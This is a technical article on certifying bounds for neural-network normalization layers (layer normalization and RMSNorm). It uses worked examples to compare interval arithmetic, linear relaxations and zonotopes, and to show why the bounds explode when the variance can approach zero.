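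Many verifiers therefore treat the slope or the tangent point as a parameter and adjust it by gradient descent to improve the final bound. Every value tried along the way has to give a sound line. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, guarantee this by shifting. For any slope m, they compute the offset

b(m) = max over t in [l, u] of f(t) − mt

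for an upper line and the corresponding minimum for a lower line. The line mt + b(m) is then sound by construction, and the optimizer can move m freely.

The offset has a closed form when one can solve f′(t) = m for t. This is possible for sigmoid and tanh, and the functions in a normalization layer are even simpler. The square has slope m at t = m/2, the square root at t = 1/(4m²), the reciprocal at t = 1/√(−m), and 1/√t at t = (−2m)^(−2/3). The lower line for the reciprocal is mt + 2√(−m), as long as the tangent point lies inside the range.

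Kern and colleagues also show that slopes outside those of the convex hull are unnecessary, because a hull slope always gives a line at least as tight. For the reciprocal, this leaves one useful upper line, the chord, and lower lines with slopes from −1/l² to −1/u². Optimizing the slope can therefore tighten the lower bound of a reciprocal but not the upper bound, where the gap of 969 arose.

Their experiments covered activation functions, not normalization layers. On a classifier of handwritten digits with r = 8/255, tuning the slopes raised the number of verified images out of 100 from 72 to 75 with the GELU activation and from 81 to 86 with LiSHT, t·tanh(t). On the same tests, α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that also tunes its lines, went from 64 to 70 with GELU and from 0 to 9 with LiSHT.

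α-CROWN has no ready-made relaxation for the activation MISH, t·tanh(ln(1 + eᵗ)), so it splits the function into elementary ones. After tuning, it verified 6 of the 100 digit images, against 66 for the method of Kern and colleagues. On a colour-image network it verified 1 against 20 and took about four times as long, which Kern and colleagues attribute to the depth that the decomposition adds to the network. MISH is a hard case for splitting because it has several steps and a product in which both factors depend on t. The penalty should be much smaller for 1/√t, because splitting it into two steps involves no product and matching the tangent points undoes the loss.

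### Division as a reciprocal followed by a product

The last step divides each centred entry by the root. Division has two varying inputs, so the verifier needs planes instead of lines. The usual route first encloses the reciprocal w = 1/y between two lines in y and then bounds the product xw with a known pair of planes. For x in [l_x, u_x] and w in [l_w, u_w], Shi and colleagues use

l_w x + l_x w − l_x l_w ≤ xw ≤ u_w x + l_x w − l_x u_w.

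The planes that bound a product xy can be derived by checking only the four corners of the box of possible inputs. The product is linear in x and in y separately, so the difference between it and a plane always has its minimum and maximum at corners. The quotient x/y is linear in x but curved in y, so a plane can be on the correct side of the surface at every corner and still cross it between two of them.

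Shi and colleagues give a numerical example of this, but it doesn't work as printed. With x and y both in [0.05, 0.15] and the plane 10x − 20y + 2, they place the smallest difference between x/y and the plane at (0.1, 0.1). The difference there is 0, but at the corner (0.05, 0.05) it is −0.5. Their point still holds, and the plane 13/12 − 5y illustrates it on the same box. This plane lies on or below x/y at all four corners and touches it at (0.05, 0.15). But at (0.05, 0.1), on the edge between two corners, the plane is about 0.58 and x/y is 0.5, so the plane is not a sound lower bound.

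A small division shows the two-step route at work. Let x be in [1, 2] and y in [1, 4], so w lies in [0.25, 1]. The chord gives w ≤ 1.25 − 0.25y, and the upper plane for the product is x + w − 1. Together they give

x/y ≤ x − 0.25y + 0.25,

which is exact at three corners of the box and reads 1.25 instead of 0.5 at the fourth, (2, 4). The midpoint tangent, w ≥ 0.8 − 0.16y, leads in the same way to x/y ≥ 0.25x − 0.16y + 0.55. At (1, 4) this is 0.16, and the true value is 0.25.

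A centred entry can be negative. If x ranges over [−1, 2] instead, w enters the upper plane with the negative coefficient l_x = −1, so the verifier has to use the lower line for the reciprocal to get an upper bound on the quotient. The resulting bound, x + 0.16y + 0.2, reaches 2.84 at (2, 4), while simple interval arithmetic gives the quotient's true maximum of 2.

The product has a second valid upper plane, l_w x + u_x w − u_x l_w. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that neither plane is always best, and combine the two. Here, bounding the reciprocal by its chord turns the second plane into 0.25x − 0.5y + 2, whose maximum over the box is exactly 2. Both planes can still have large coefficients when the denominator is small. When y ranges over [l, u], the first has the coefficient 1/l on x, and the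 second has the coefficient −u_x/(lu) on y.

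## Why do bounds on layer normalization explode when the variance can approach zero?

An upper bound on a quotient grows without limit as the lower bound on its denominator approaches zero. In layer normalization, interval arithmetic can give the denominator a lower bound near zero on input sets where its true value stays well above that. The size of the bound on the quotient then depends on the stabilizer ε, which barely affects the network's actual outputs.

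### The bound, step by step

Suppose a layer has n entries, each within r of its value at x₀, and let c_i⁰ be the i-th centred entry at x₀. An interval verifier goes through the layer in this order:

1. Subtract the mean. The centred entry c_i lies in [c_i⁰ − R, c_i⁰ + R], with R = 2r(1 − 1/n).
2. Square. The largest value of c_i² is (|c_i⁰| + R)². The smallest is (|c_i⁰| − R)², or 0 if the range of c_i contains 0.
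3. Average the lower ends and the upper ends of the squares, which gives a range [L, U] for the variance σ².
4. Add ε and take the root, which gives [√(L + ε), √(U + ε)].
5. Invert, which gives [1/√(U + ε), 1/√(L + ε)].
6. Multiply by the range of c_i. If c_i⁰ + R is positive, the upper bound is (c_i⁰ + R)/√(L + ε).
7. Multiply by γ_i and add β_i.

The formula for R comes from treating centring as a single linear map. In c_i, the entry x_i has weight 1 − 1/n and each of the other n − 1 entries has weight −1/n, so the absolute weights sum to 2(1 − 1/n).

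The example input is x₀ = (3, 1, −1, −3), with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 5, so the first output, y₁, is 3/√5 ≈ 1.34. With four entries, R = 1.5r. The table shows the steps for y₁. The ranges of c₃ and c₄ are those of c₂ and c₁ with the signs reversed.

| Quantity | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | [2.25, 3.75] | [1.5, 4.5] | [0, 6] |
| c₂ | [0.25, 1.75] | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−2, 4] |
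| c₁² | [5.06, 14.06] | [2.25, 20.25] | [0, 36] |
| c₂² | [0.06, 3.06] | [0, 6.25] | [0, 16] |
| σ² | [2.56, 8.56] | [1.125, 13.25] | [0, 26] |
| √(σ² + ε) | [1.60, 2.93] | [1.06, 3.64] | [0.0032, 5.10] |
| 1/√(σ² + ε) | [0.34, 0.62] | [0.27, 0.94] | [0.20, 316] |
| Bound on y₁ | [0.77, 2.34] | [0.41, 4.24] | [0, 1,897] |
| True range of y₁ | [1.09, 1.53] | [0.82, 1.65] | [0, 1.73] |

The true maximum hardly moves as r grows from 0.5 to 2, while the upper bound goes from 2.34 to about 1,900.

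### What careless centring adds

The table assumes that the verifier computes exact bounds on the centred inputs. A verifier that first bounds the mean and then subtracts it from x_i gets ranges of half-width 2r instead of 1.5r. The bound on y₁ at r = 0.5 then becomes [0.63, 2.83]. The lower bound on the variance reaches 0 at r = 1.5 instead of r = 2.

LeanCert's *Transformer Components*, a Lean implementation with a proof that its intervals are sound, computes the mean separately, which its documentation says causes "significant overestimation". In the documentation's example, x and the mean both lie in [0.9, 1.1], and the computed interval for their difference is [−0.2, 0.2] instead of [0, 0]. But [0, 0] is correct only if all the entries are always equal. If four entries vary independently, the exact range is [−0.15, 0.15], and with hundreds of entries it is almost [−0.2, 0.2]. Exact centring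 therefore tightens the interval only slightly in a wide layer with independent perturbations.

LeanCert also squares a centred entry by multiplying its interval by itself, which is another case of the dependency problem. Interval multiplication allows the two factors to have opposite signs, so [−1, 3] times itself gives [−3, 9] instead of [0, 9]. In the example at r = 1, separate centring and this squaring together give the variance a lower bound of −1. The intervals are still sound, and the soundness proof has a fallback for denominators the ordinary reciprocal rule doesn't cover.

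### Two causes of the explosion

Even with exact centring and proper squaring, the lower bound on the square of a centred entry is 0 whenever that entry's range contains 0. Shi and colleagues identify this as the reason layer normalization is hard to verify. For larger perturbations, many of the ranges contain 0, so the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes small and the upper bound on the output becomes large.

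Each lower bound of 0 is correct on its own, because some input makes that centred entry 0. The error comes from adding up minima that occur at different inputs. At r = 2, c₁ is 0 only at x = (1, 3, 1, −1), and c₄ is 0 only at x = (1, −1, −3, −1). The variance is 2 at both inputs. No single input makes all four squares 0, but the average of their lower bounds is 0.

In a wide layer, the lower bound L falls toward 0 more gradually as r grows. Suppose the entries of x₀ are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s. At r = s/4, about 38% of the centred ranges contain 0, and L is about 42% of the variance at x₀. At r = s/2 the figures are 68% and 15%, and at r = s they are 95% and 1.2%.

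The other cause is that the verifier bounds the numerator and the denominator independently. At r = 1, it gets the upper bound of 4.24 by dividing the largest c₁, 4.5, by the square root of the smallest variance, 1.125. But c₁ equals 4.5 only at x = (4, 0, −2, −4), where the variance is 8.75 and the output is 1.52. A large centred entry makes the variance large, and separate bounds ignore this, so the bound at r = 0.5 is already about 50% above the true maximum, although no centred range contains 0 there.

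For r between 2/3 and 2 the two effects combine into a short formula. The ranges of c₂ and c₃ contain 0, and c₁ and c₄ each contribute (3 − 1.5r)² to the sum of the lower bounds. Leaving ε aside, the upper bound on y₁ is

(3 + 1.5r)/√((3 − 1.5r)²/2) = √2 (2 + r)/(2 − r).

This is 4.24 at r = 1, 9.90 at r = 1.5 and 55 at r = 1.9, and it diverges at r = 2.

### The zero variance is an artefact

At r = 2, every input in the box has a variance of at least 0.5. The first entry is at least 1 and the last is at most −1, so they differ by at least 2. Whatever the mean is, their squared distances from it add up to at least 2²/2 = 2, and dividing by the number of entries, 4, gives 0.5. The input (1, 0, 0, −1) has exactly this variance. The variance can only be 0 if all the entries are equal, which first becomes possible at r = 3.

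*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) proves a bound that gives a quicker check for any number of entries. If every entry moves by at most r, then √(σ² + ε) also moves by at most r. The proof uses the fact that centring never increases the root mean square of a vector, so the root mean square of the change in the centred entries is at most r. In the example, the denominator is 2.236 at x₀, so at r = 2 it is at least 0.236, which is about 75 times the lower bound of 0.0032 from the intervals.

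The output itself also has a limit that doesn't depend on the input set. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a method for proving which words a transformer attends to, show that |y_i − β_i| never exceeds |γ_i|√(n − 1). The centred entries add up to zero, so c₁ = −(c₂ + … + c_n). The square of a sum of n − 1 numbers is at most n − 1 times the sum of their squares, hence

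c₁² ≤ (n − 1)(c₂² + … + c_n²) = (n − 1)(nσ² − c₁²),

which rearranges to c₁² ≤ (n − 1)σ². Adding ε to the denominator only makes the output smaller. With four entries the limit is √3 ≈ 1.73, so a bound of 1,900 is more than a thousand times too large for any input at all.

Replacing the lower bound of 0 with the true minimum of 0.5 would lower the upper bound at r = 2 to 6/√0.5 ≈ 8.5. That is still about five times too large, because the numerator and denominator are bounded separately.

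Sometimes the variance really can be small, and the layer is then steep, because its largest slope, leaving γ aside, is 1/√(σ² + ε). *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* shows that scaling up the centred entries changes the output very little, while moving them at right angles to that direction changes it at the full rate. At r = 2 the slope is at most 1/√0.5 ≈ 1.4 throughout the box, but at an input whose entries are all equal it is 316. From r = 3 onwards the box contains both (0, 0, 0, 0), where y₁ = 0, and (0.01, 0, 0, 0), where y₁ ≈ 1.40. A verifier can't avoid wide ranges on such a box, but even there the output stays within ±1.73.

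### What the stabilizer does

Once L is 0, the denominator's lower bound is √ε and the upper bound on the output is (c_i⁰ + R)/√ε. The stabilizer ε keeps this bound finite, but the bound's size reflects 1/√ε rather than the network's behaviour. With ε = 0, as in the 2016 formula, the interval verifier would have no finite upper bound at r = 2. This rarely comes up in practice, as *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) reports that every implementation known to its authors includes the constant.

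Software libraries choose quite different values. By default, layer normalization uses 10⁻⁵ in PyTorch, 10⁻⁶ in Flax and 10⁻³ in Keras, and Hugging Face's standard configuration for the language model BERT sets 10⁻¹². The choice gives very different bounds on y₁ at r = 2:

| ε | Interval upper bound on y₁ | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 190 | 1.73 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,897 | 1.73 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 | 1.73 |
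| 10⁻¹² | 6,000,000 | 1.73 |

The variance is at least 0.5 throughout this box, so changing ε from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ changes the true output by at most 0.1%, but it changes the upper bound by a factor of about 32,000. Two networks with the same weights and nearly identical outputs can therefore get very different bounds, and someone comparing verification results across libraries could mistake that for a difference in robustness.

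The effect depends on L being close to 0. At r = 1, where L is 1.125, the same change in ε moves the upper bound only from 4.243 to 4.241. So ε can have almost no effect in tests at small radii but largely determine the bound at a slightly larger one.

### From one layer to the next

A range that is too wide at one normalization layer becomes an input range for the next one.

Applying the same normalization repeatedly isolates this effect. The output of layer normalization has mean 0 and, apart from ε, variance 1, so a second normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0 returns it practically unchanged. At r = 0.5 the true maximum of the first entry is 1.53 after one, two or three layers. Interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 2.34 after the first layer, 7.10 after the second and about 2,630 after the third. The ranges entering the second layer are already too wide, so the lower bound on its variance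 drops to 0.13, and by the third layer every centred range contains 0.

At r = 1 the bounds explode one layer sooner, with the upper bound reaching about 1,565 after the second layer. So a radius that looks safe for one normalization layer may be far too large for several in a row. Shi and colleagues count one normalization after the embedding layer and two in every transformer layer, or seven in a three-layer network. Real networks also have other operations between the normalizations, which widen interval bounds further. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a study of networks that encode signals for noisy channels, describes interval bounds on deep networks as often vacuous.

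### What linear bounds and zonotopes recover

Linear bounds keep the connection between the centred entries for longer. At r = 1 the tangent rule gives c₁² ≥ 6c₁ − 9 and c₄² ≥ −6c₄ − 9, while c₂² and c₃² get the lower line 0. Averaging the four lines gives

σ² ≥ 1.5(c₁ − c₄) − 4.5 = 1.5(x₁ − x₄) − 4.5.

The mean cancels out. Since x₁ − x₄ is at least 4, the variance is at least 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.125, and the true minimum is 2. The chord for 1/√t and the product plane u_w c₁ + l_x w − l_x u_w then give an upper bound on y₁, where w = 1/√t and l_x is the lower end of c₁.

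| r | Intervals | Linear bounds | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.34 | 1.80 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 3.20 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 9.90 | 4.79 | 1.71 |
| 1.9 | 55.1 | 10.9 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1,897 | 1,897 | 1.73 |

Linear bounds improve most on intervals just before the explosion. At r = 1.9, the lower bound on the variance is 0.285 with linear bounds and 0.011 with intervals. At r = 2 the gain vanishes, because the ranges of c₁ and c₄ have an endpoint at 0 and the tangent rule gives all four squares the lower line 0. The rule causes this loss, since tangents at c₁ = 1 and c₄ = −1 would give the exact lower bound of 0.5 on the variance, although each line is negative over part of its range.

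A zonotope can lose the lower bound even sooner. In the smallest parallelogram around a square, the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint of the range, so in the example the lower bound on the variance is

(6(x₁ − x₄) + 2(x₂ − x₃) − 20)/4 ≥ 5 − 4r.

At r = 0.5 this bound is 3, better than the interval bound of 2.56. At r = 1 it is 1, slightly worse than the interval bound, and from r = 1.25 it is zero or negative. A verifier then has to use the interval bound or move its tangents, which makes the parallelogram larger.

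The final multiplication passes on any remaining looseness. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, use linear bounds for a product of two varying quantities. The gap between the product and the best plane, averaged over the rectangle of possible inputs, equals the two half-widths multiplied together. With the interval ranges of c₁ and the reciprocal, this average gap is 0.11 at r = 0.5, 0.50 at r = 1 and 474 at r = 2. The best convex or concave quadratic bounds would reduce it by only a third.

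Across a whole network, linear bounds certify much larger perturbations than intervals do, even without any division. Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on sentiment classifiers whose normalization only subtracted the mean, perturbing one word of a Yelp review at a time. With one, two and three transformer layers, the average certified radius from intervals was 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With linear bounds it was 0.043, 0.013 and 0.006, for perturbations bounded separately in each entry.

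The direction of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are. When a verifier carries linear bounds forwards, each affine layer multiplies the difference between the upper and lower coefficients by |W|, so the difference tends to grow. When it works backwards from the output, it multiplies the coefficients by W itself, so positive and negative terms can cancel. On smaller versions of the Yelp classifier, Shi and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.084 in 13 seconds with a mostly forward calculation, and 0.136 in 144 seconds with a fully backward one. Using forward steps only in the attention layers kept the radius at 0.136 and took 26 seconds.

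It is less clear how zonotopes compare with backward linear bounds. Huang and colleagues credit zonotopes with greater speed on transformers but not with better verification results, which is hard to reconcile with the 28-fold gain that Bonaert and colleagues reported. The two comparisons probably use different baselines. Deep networks remain a problem for zonotopes because each nonlinear operation adds noise terms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that for polynomial zonotopes, a more expressive variant, this growth prevents layer-by-layer propagation beyond one transformer layer.

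## Is RMSNorm easier to bound than layer normalization?

RMSNorm is easier to bound if the input set is a box, meaning that each entry has its own range and varies independently of the others. There is no mean to subtract, so the denominator depends only on the squares of the entries. The mean square is smallest when every entry is as close to 0 as its range allows, and a single input in the box achieves this for all entries at once. If x_i⁰ is the i-th entry of x₀, then

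smallest mean square = (1/n) Σ_i max(|x_i⁰| − r, 0)².

Interval arithmetic computes exactly this number. For layer normalization, interval arithmetic adds up minima that occur at different inputs, because every centred entry depends on the shared mean.

The example input x₀ = (3, 1, −1, −3) has mean 0, so both layers give y₁ ≈ 1.34 there. With γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵ as before, the upper bounds on y₁ are:

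| r | Layer normalization, intervals | RMSNorm, intervals | RMSNorm, true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.34 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1,897 | 7.07 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2,372 | 1,897 | 2.00 |

RMSNorm's interval bound also becomes very large, but only at r = 3, where the box contains the all-zero input and the denominator really can be √ε. A box around x₀ contains that input only if r is at least the largest absolute entry of x₀. Layer normalization's interval bound becomes very large at r = 2, even though the true variance is still at least 0.5 there.

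In a wide layer, RMSNorm can handle about twice the perturbation radius that layer normalization can, because subtracting the mean lets an entry move by almost 2r instead of r. If the entries of x₀ are roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, then at r = s/2 the smallest possible mean square in RMSNorm is about 42% of its value at x₀, while the interval lower bound on the variance in layer normalization is 15% of the variance at x₀.

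A non-zero mean makes RMSNorm even easier to bound. Adding 10 to every entry gives (13, 11, 9, 7), which doesn't change the output of layer normalization or its bound of 1,897 at r = 2. For RMSNorm, interval arithmetic now bounds y₁ within [0.90, 1.81] at the same radius.

### The exact range of each output

At r = 0.5 the mean square lies in [3.25, 7.25] and the denominator in [1.80, 2.69], so chained intervals put y₁ in [0.93, 1.94]. The upper end divides x₁ = 3.5 by 1.80, but the denominator is only that small if x₁ = 2.5. This is the dependency problem again, and here a small rewriting removes it. Let S be the sum of the squares of all the other entries. Then, leaving out γ_i and β_i,

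y_i = x_i / √((x_i² + S)/n + ε).

In a box, x_i and S vary independently. The derivative with respect to x_i is

(S/n + ε) / ((x_i² + S)/n + ε)^(3/2),

which is always positive, so the output increases with x_i. A larger S pulls the output towards 0. If x_i ranges over [l, u] and S over [S₋, S₊], the extremes are therefore

largest y_i = u/√((u² + S₋)/n + ε) if u ≥ 0, with S₊ in place of S₋ if u < 0,

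smallest y_i = l/√((l² + S₊)/n + ε) if l ≥ 0, with S₋ in place of S₊ if l < 0.

Some input in the box reaches each extreme, so the range is exact. For y₁ at r = 0.5, S lies in [6.75, 16.75], so y₁ ranges from 2.5/√(23/4) ≈ 1.04 to 3.5/√(19/4) ≈ 1.61. When the range of xᵢ contains 0, both extremes of yᵢ occur at S₋. For example, at r = 2, x₂ lies in [−1, 3] and S₋ is 2, so y₂ ranges from −1/√(3/4) ≈ −1.15 to 3/√(11/4) ≈ 1.81.

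The calculation takes one pass over the entries. The verifier adds up each entry's smallest and largest possible squares once, then subtracts entry i's contribution from each sum to get S₋ and S₊, rounding outwards to keep the result sound. The same rewriting also works on centred entries, although those aren't independent of each other.

How much the closed form gains depends on the width of the layer. If m is the smallest value of x_i² and L the smallest mean square, the interval upper bound exceeds the exact one by a factor of

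√(1 + (u² − m)/(n(L + ε))).

This is 1.21 in the example. For an entry equal to s in a layer with 4,096 normally distributed entries, the excess is 0.06% at r = s/2, about 9% at r = 2s, and a factor of about 3 at r = 3s. So in a wide layer, plain intervals are almost exact for each output until the denominator can get close to zero.

Linear bounds can do worse than intervals on the denominator. The tangent rule from Shi and colleagues keeps each lower line non-negative, but at the end of the range nearest 0 the line lies below the true minimum of the square. At r = 1 the four lines give a lower bound of 1.5 on the mean square, while intervals give the exact minimum of 2. From r = 1.5 the lines give 0, although the true minimum does not reach 0 until r = 3. A verifier that uses linear bounds should also keep the interval result. It could also draw each tangent at the end of the range nearest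 0, which makes the minimum exact.

RMSNorm's outputs also have a limit that holds for every input. *MXNorm* (2026), which proposes a more efficient replacement for RMSNorm, gives a short proof. The mean square of n entries is at least x_i²/n, so the denominator is at least |x_i|/√n and the output can't exceed √n in absolute value, or |γ_i|√n with a learned scale. For four entries the limit is 2, compared with √3 for layer normalization. Clipping the bound of 1,897 at r = 3 to this limit gives the exact maximum, up to the effect of ε. For 4,096 entries the limit is 64, which is weak because the outputs have a root mean square of about 1.

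### What separate ranges lose

Even exact ranges for the individual outputs form a box that the outputs don't fill. At r = 0.5, y₁ lies in [1.04, 1.61] and y₂ in [0.19, 0.77], and y₃ and y₄ have the mirror-image ranges. The squares of the four outputs always add up to 4, apart from the effect of ε. At the corner (1.61, 0.77, −0.77, −1.61) they add up to about 6.4, so no input produces that point.

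These loose ranges usually affect the next layer. In the transformer blocks that *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) analyses, the matrices that compute queries, keys and values for attention take the output of RMSNorm directly as their input, as do the gates of the feed-forward layer. If such a matrix computes y₁ − y₄, the separate ranges of y₁ and y₄ give [2.09, 3.21], which is three times as wide as the true range of [2.43, 2.80].

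A verifier can recover part of this with a constraint on all the outputs together. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that the whole output vector lies in a ball around the origin, with radius √n times the largest |γ_i|. In the example the radius is 2, so y₁ − y₄ is at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83, close to the true maximum of 2.80. For y₂ alone, the ball gives an upper bound of 2 and the range gives a tighter one of 0.77, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

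Applying the same normalization several times shows how the loss accumulates. RMSNorm leaves its own output practically unchanged, so the true maximum of the first entry stays at 1.61. The upper bounds at r = 0.5 are:

| Layers in a row | Layer normalization, intervals | RMSNorm, intervals | RMSNorm, closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 7.10 | 2.90 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 2,630 | 6.47 | 1.73 |

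The closed form is exact for the first layer only. The second layer receives a box that contains unreachable points, so even its exact range over that box is too wide. The same happens wherever RMSNorm sits inside a network, because earlier operations correlate its inputs and a box cannot represent those correlations.

### Near the origin

The formula for RMSNorm's sensitivity appears in work on a quite different subject, the training of language models by reinforcement learning. Write D for the denominator, √((1/n) Σ_j x_j² + ε). Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, show that the matrix of derivatives, leaving γ aside, is

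(1/D)(I − xxᵀ/(nD²)),

where I is the identity matrix. As in layer normalization, the output changes fastest when the input moves at right angles to x. That rate is 1/D (along x it is ε/D³), and since D is never below √ε, the global limit is 1/√ε times the largest |γ_i|. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves the same limit for layer normalization, so dropping the mean brings no improvement in the worst case.

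The limit over a given box does improve, because a verifier can compute the smallest D exactly. In the example, the largest rate is 0.55 at r = 0.5, 0.71 at r = 1 and 1.41 at r = 2. It jumps to 316 at r = 3, because the box then contains the all-zero input. No tighter bounding method can avoid a wide output range on that box, which is also true for layer normalization.

In real language models, the entries of x come from the residual stream, a vector kept for each text position, to which every layer adds its output. The stabilizer matters only if this vector is very short. With 4,096 entries and ε = 10⁻⁵, the mean square equals ε when the vector's length is about 0.2. Theoretical work tends to assume that the vector isn't very short. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the normalized vector's length stays between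 two positive multiples of √n, assuming the denominator is bounded away from zero. A proof in *When to Stop Reusing* relies on a mean square of at least ε, which guarantees that the squared length of the output before scaling is at least n/2.

These assumptions are probably harmless for ordinary text, but a verifier has to prove them for every input in its set, using ranges that earlier layers may have made too wide. The denominator stays above √ε if at least one entry provably stays away from 0. With 4,096 entries, a single entry of absolute value at least 6.4 keeps the denominator at 0.1 or more.

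### Language models and verifiers

RMSNorm is common in language models with published weights. Chen and colleagues describe a transformer block with RMSNorm before each sublayer as the basis of Llama and Qwen. Comments in the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, refer to the Llama and Gemma versions, and Shekhar's introductory blog post, *What is RMSNorm?*, adds Mistral, PaLM and DeepSeek. A verifier would have to reproduce small differences between versions. One version in vLLM multiplies by the stored weight and another by 1 plus the stored weight, so a tool that always used the stored weight as γ would sometimes bound the wrong function.

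Searches in late 2026 found no published verifier that bounds RMSNorm inside a complete language model, though one may exist. A general library such as auto_LiRPA may be able to process the layer, because RMSNorm consists of squares, a mean, a square root, a reciprocal and a product, which all have known relaxations. But recent work on verifying transformers mostly avoids the division or is limited to small models.

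*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) comes closest to a real language model, with certificates for every attention head of GPT-2 small. The certificates are tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. They never bound a normalization layer, because Ataei perturbs the vectors after GPT-2's layer normalization, one head at a time, and holds the scale of the final normalization fixed when bounding a difference between two output scores.

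Liu and colleagues verified transformers with up to six layers and certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method, but their standard models use normalization without the variance. Huang and colleagues stopped at three attention layers, which they attributed to both the verification techniques and their limited GPU resources. Their method took up to 100 seconds to check one radius for one input on a three-layer network. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe memory as another obstacle. Standard implementations of bound propagation keep all weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU, and splitting them across two GPUs roughly halved the peak memory on each.

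Computer-checked proofs haven't filled the gap. TorchLean can run GPT-style models, but George and colleagues report bounds only for small classifiers and controllers. They also treat the GPU code for normalization as an outside component that Lean doesn't verify. The Lean theorems in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) cover only errors in individual matrix multiplications.

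Some work on "verified" language models gives guarantees other than bounds on layer outputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) encodes RMSNorm in integer arithmetic, with ε = 1, so that a provider can prove it ran the model correctly. The proof covers one run on one input, so it does not bound outputs over a set of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses samples of a model's output to test whether its distribution is close to that of a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that generates strings and is easier to analyse. The test does not require bounding layers or access to the model's weights, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

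## How can layer normalization be bounded more tightly without changing the network?

At r = 2, chained intervals give the first output an upper bound of 1,897, but the true maximum is 1.73. A verifier can remove almost all of this difference by using better arithmetic on the same set of inputs. The example is still x₀ = (3, 1, −1, −3) with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵, which is too small to affect the rounded figures below. D is the denominator √(σ² + ε).

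### The smallest variance in a box

The mean of a list is the number m that makes the sum of squared distances to the entries smallest, so

σ² = min over m of (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − m)².

To find the smallest variance over a box, the verifier can minimize over the entries first and over m afterwards. For a fixed m the entries no longer affect one another, and each x_i should be as close to m as its range [l_i, u_i] allows. Hence

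smallest σ² = min over m of (1/n) Σ_i dist(m, [l_i, u_i])²,

where dist is the distance from m to the nearest point of the range, or 0 if m lies inside it. This is a convex problem in one variable.

In the example, the best m is 0. At r = 0.5, the distances are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so the smallest variance is 3.25. The smallest variance is 2 at r = 1 and 0.5 at r = 2. Chained intervals give 2.56, 1.125 and 0 for the same three values of r.

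The function being minimized, g(m), is a single parabola between neighbouring endpoints of the ranges. A program can find its minimum by sorting the 2n endpoints and going through them once, which takes about n log n steps. Bisection also works, but stopping early is unsafe because the value of g at any m other than the best one is too large to be a lower bound. If bisection has narrowed the best m down to [a, b], the tangent at a gives a safe lower bound, g(a) + g′(a)(b − a).

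With this calculation, the same lower bound on the variance holds at twice the radius in a wide layer. For roughly normal entries with standard deviation s and r = s/2, it raises the bound from 15% to about 42% of the variance at x₀, the same share as for RMSNorm.

For the correlated inputs inside a network, the verifier can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any weights w_i whose mean square is at most 1,

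D ≥ (1/n) Σ_i w_i c_i.

The right-hand side is affine in x, so linear bounds and zonotopes can carry it back to the network's input without loss. With w = (√2, 0, 0, −√2) it becomes

D ≥ (x₁ − x₄)/(2√2),

which holds for every input. On the example's box it gives exactly √2 at r = 1 and 0.707 at r = 2, the square roots of the true minima. The tangent rule for separate squares gave a variance bound of 0 at r = 2. Here one inequality covers the squares, the average and the root together, so no individual line has to stay above zero.

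The largest variance is harder to compute. The variance is convex in x, so its maximum over the box lies at one of the 2ⁿ corners. If every range has the same width, only n + 1 corners need checking, because when k entries are at their upper bounds, the variance is largest if they are the k entries with the largest upper bounds. With unequal widths the problem is NP-hard. If the ranges are [−a_i, a_i], every corner has the same mean square, so the variance is largest when the signed sum of the a_i is closest to zero. Deciding whether that sum can be exactly zero is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

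Dividing the range of c₁ by the exact range of D bounds y₁ within [0.84, 2.08] at r = 0.5. The remaining looseness comes from bounding the numerator and denominator separately.

### Writing each centred entry once

The rewriting that gave exact ranges for RMSNorm also helps here. Let S_i be the sum of the squares of all the other centred entries. If c_i is positive, dividing the numerator and denominator by c_i gives

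y_i = 1/√(1/n + (S_i/n + ε)/c_i²).

Now c_i occurs once. For an upper bound, the verifier inserts the largest c_i and the smallest S_i. At r = 0.5 these are 3.75 and 5.1875, which gives 1.71. The 1/n under the root also keeps the bound from exceeding √n, which is 2 in the example. If the range of c_i contains 0, the verifier cannot divide by c_i, but the undivided ratio still increases with c_i, so the verifier can insert the endpoints into that ratio instead.

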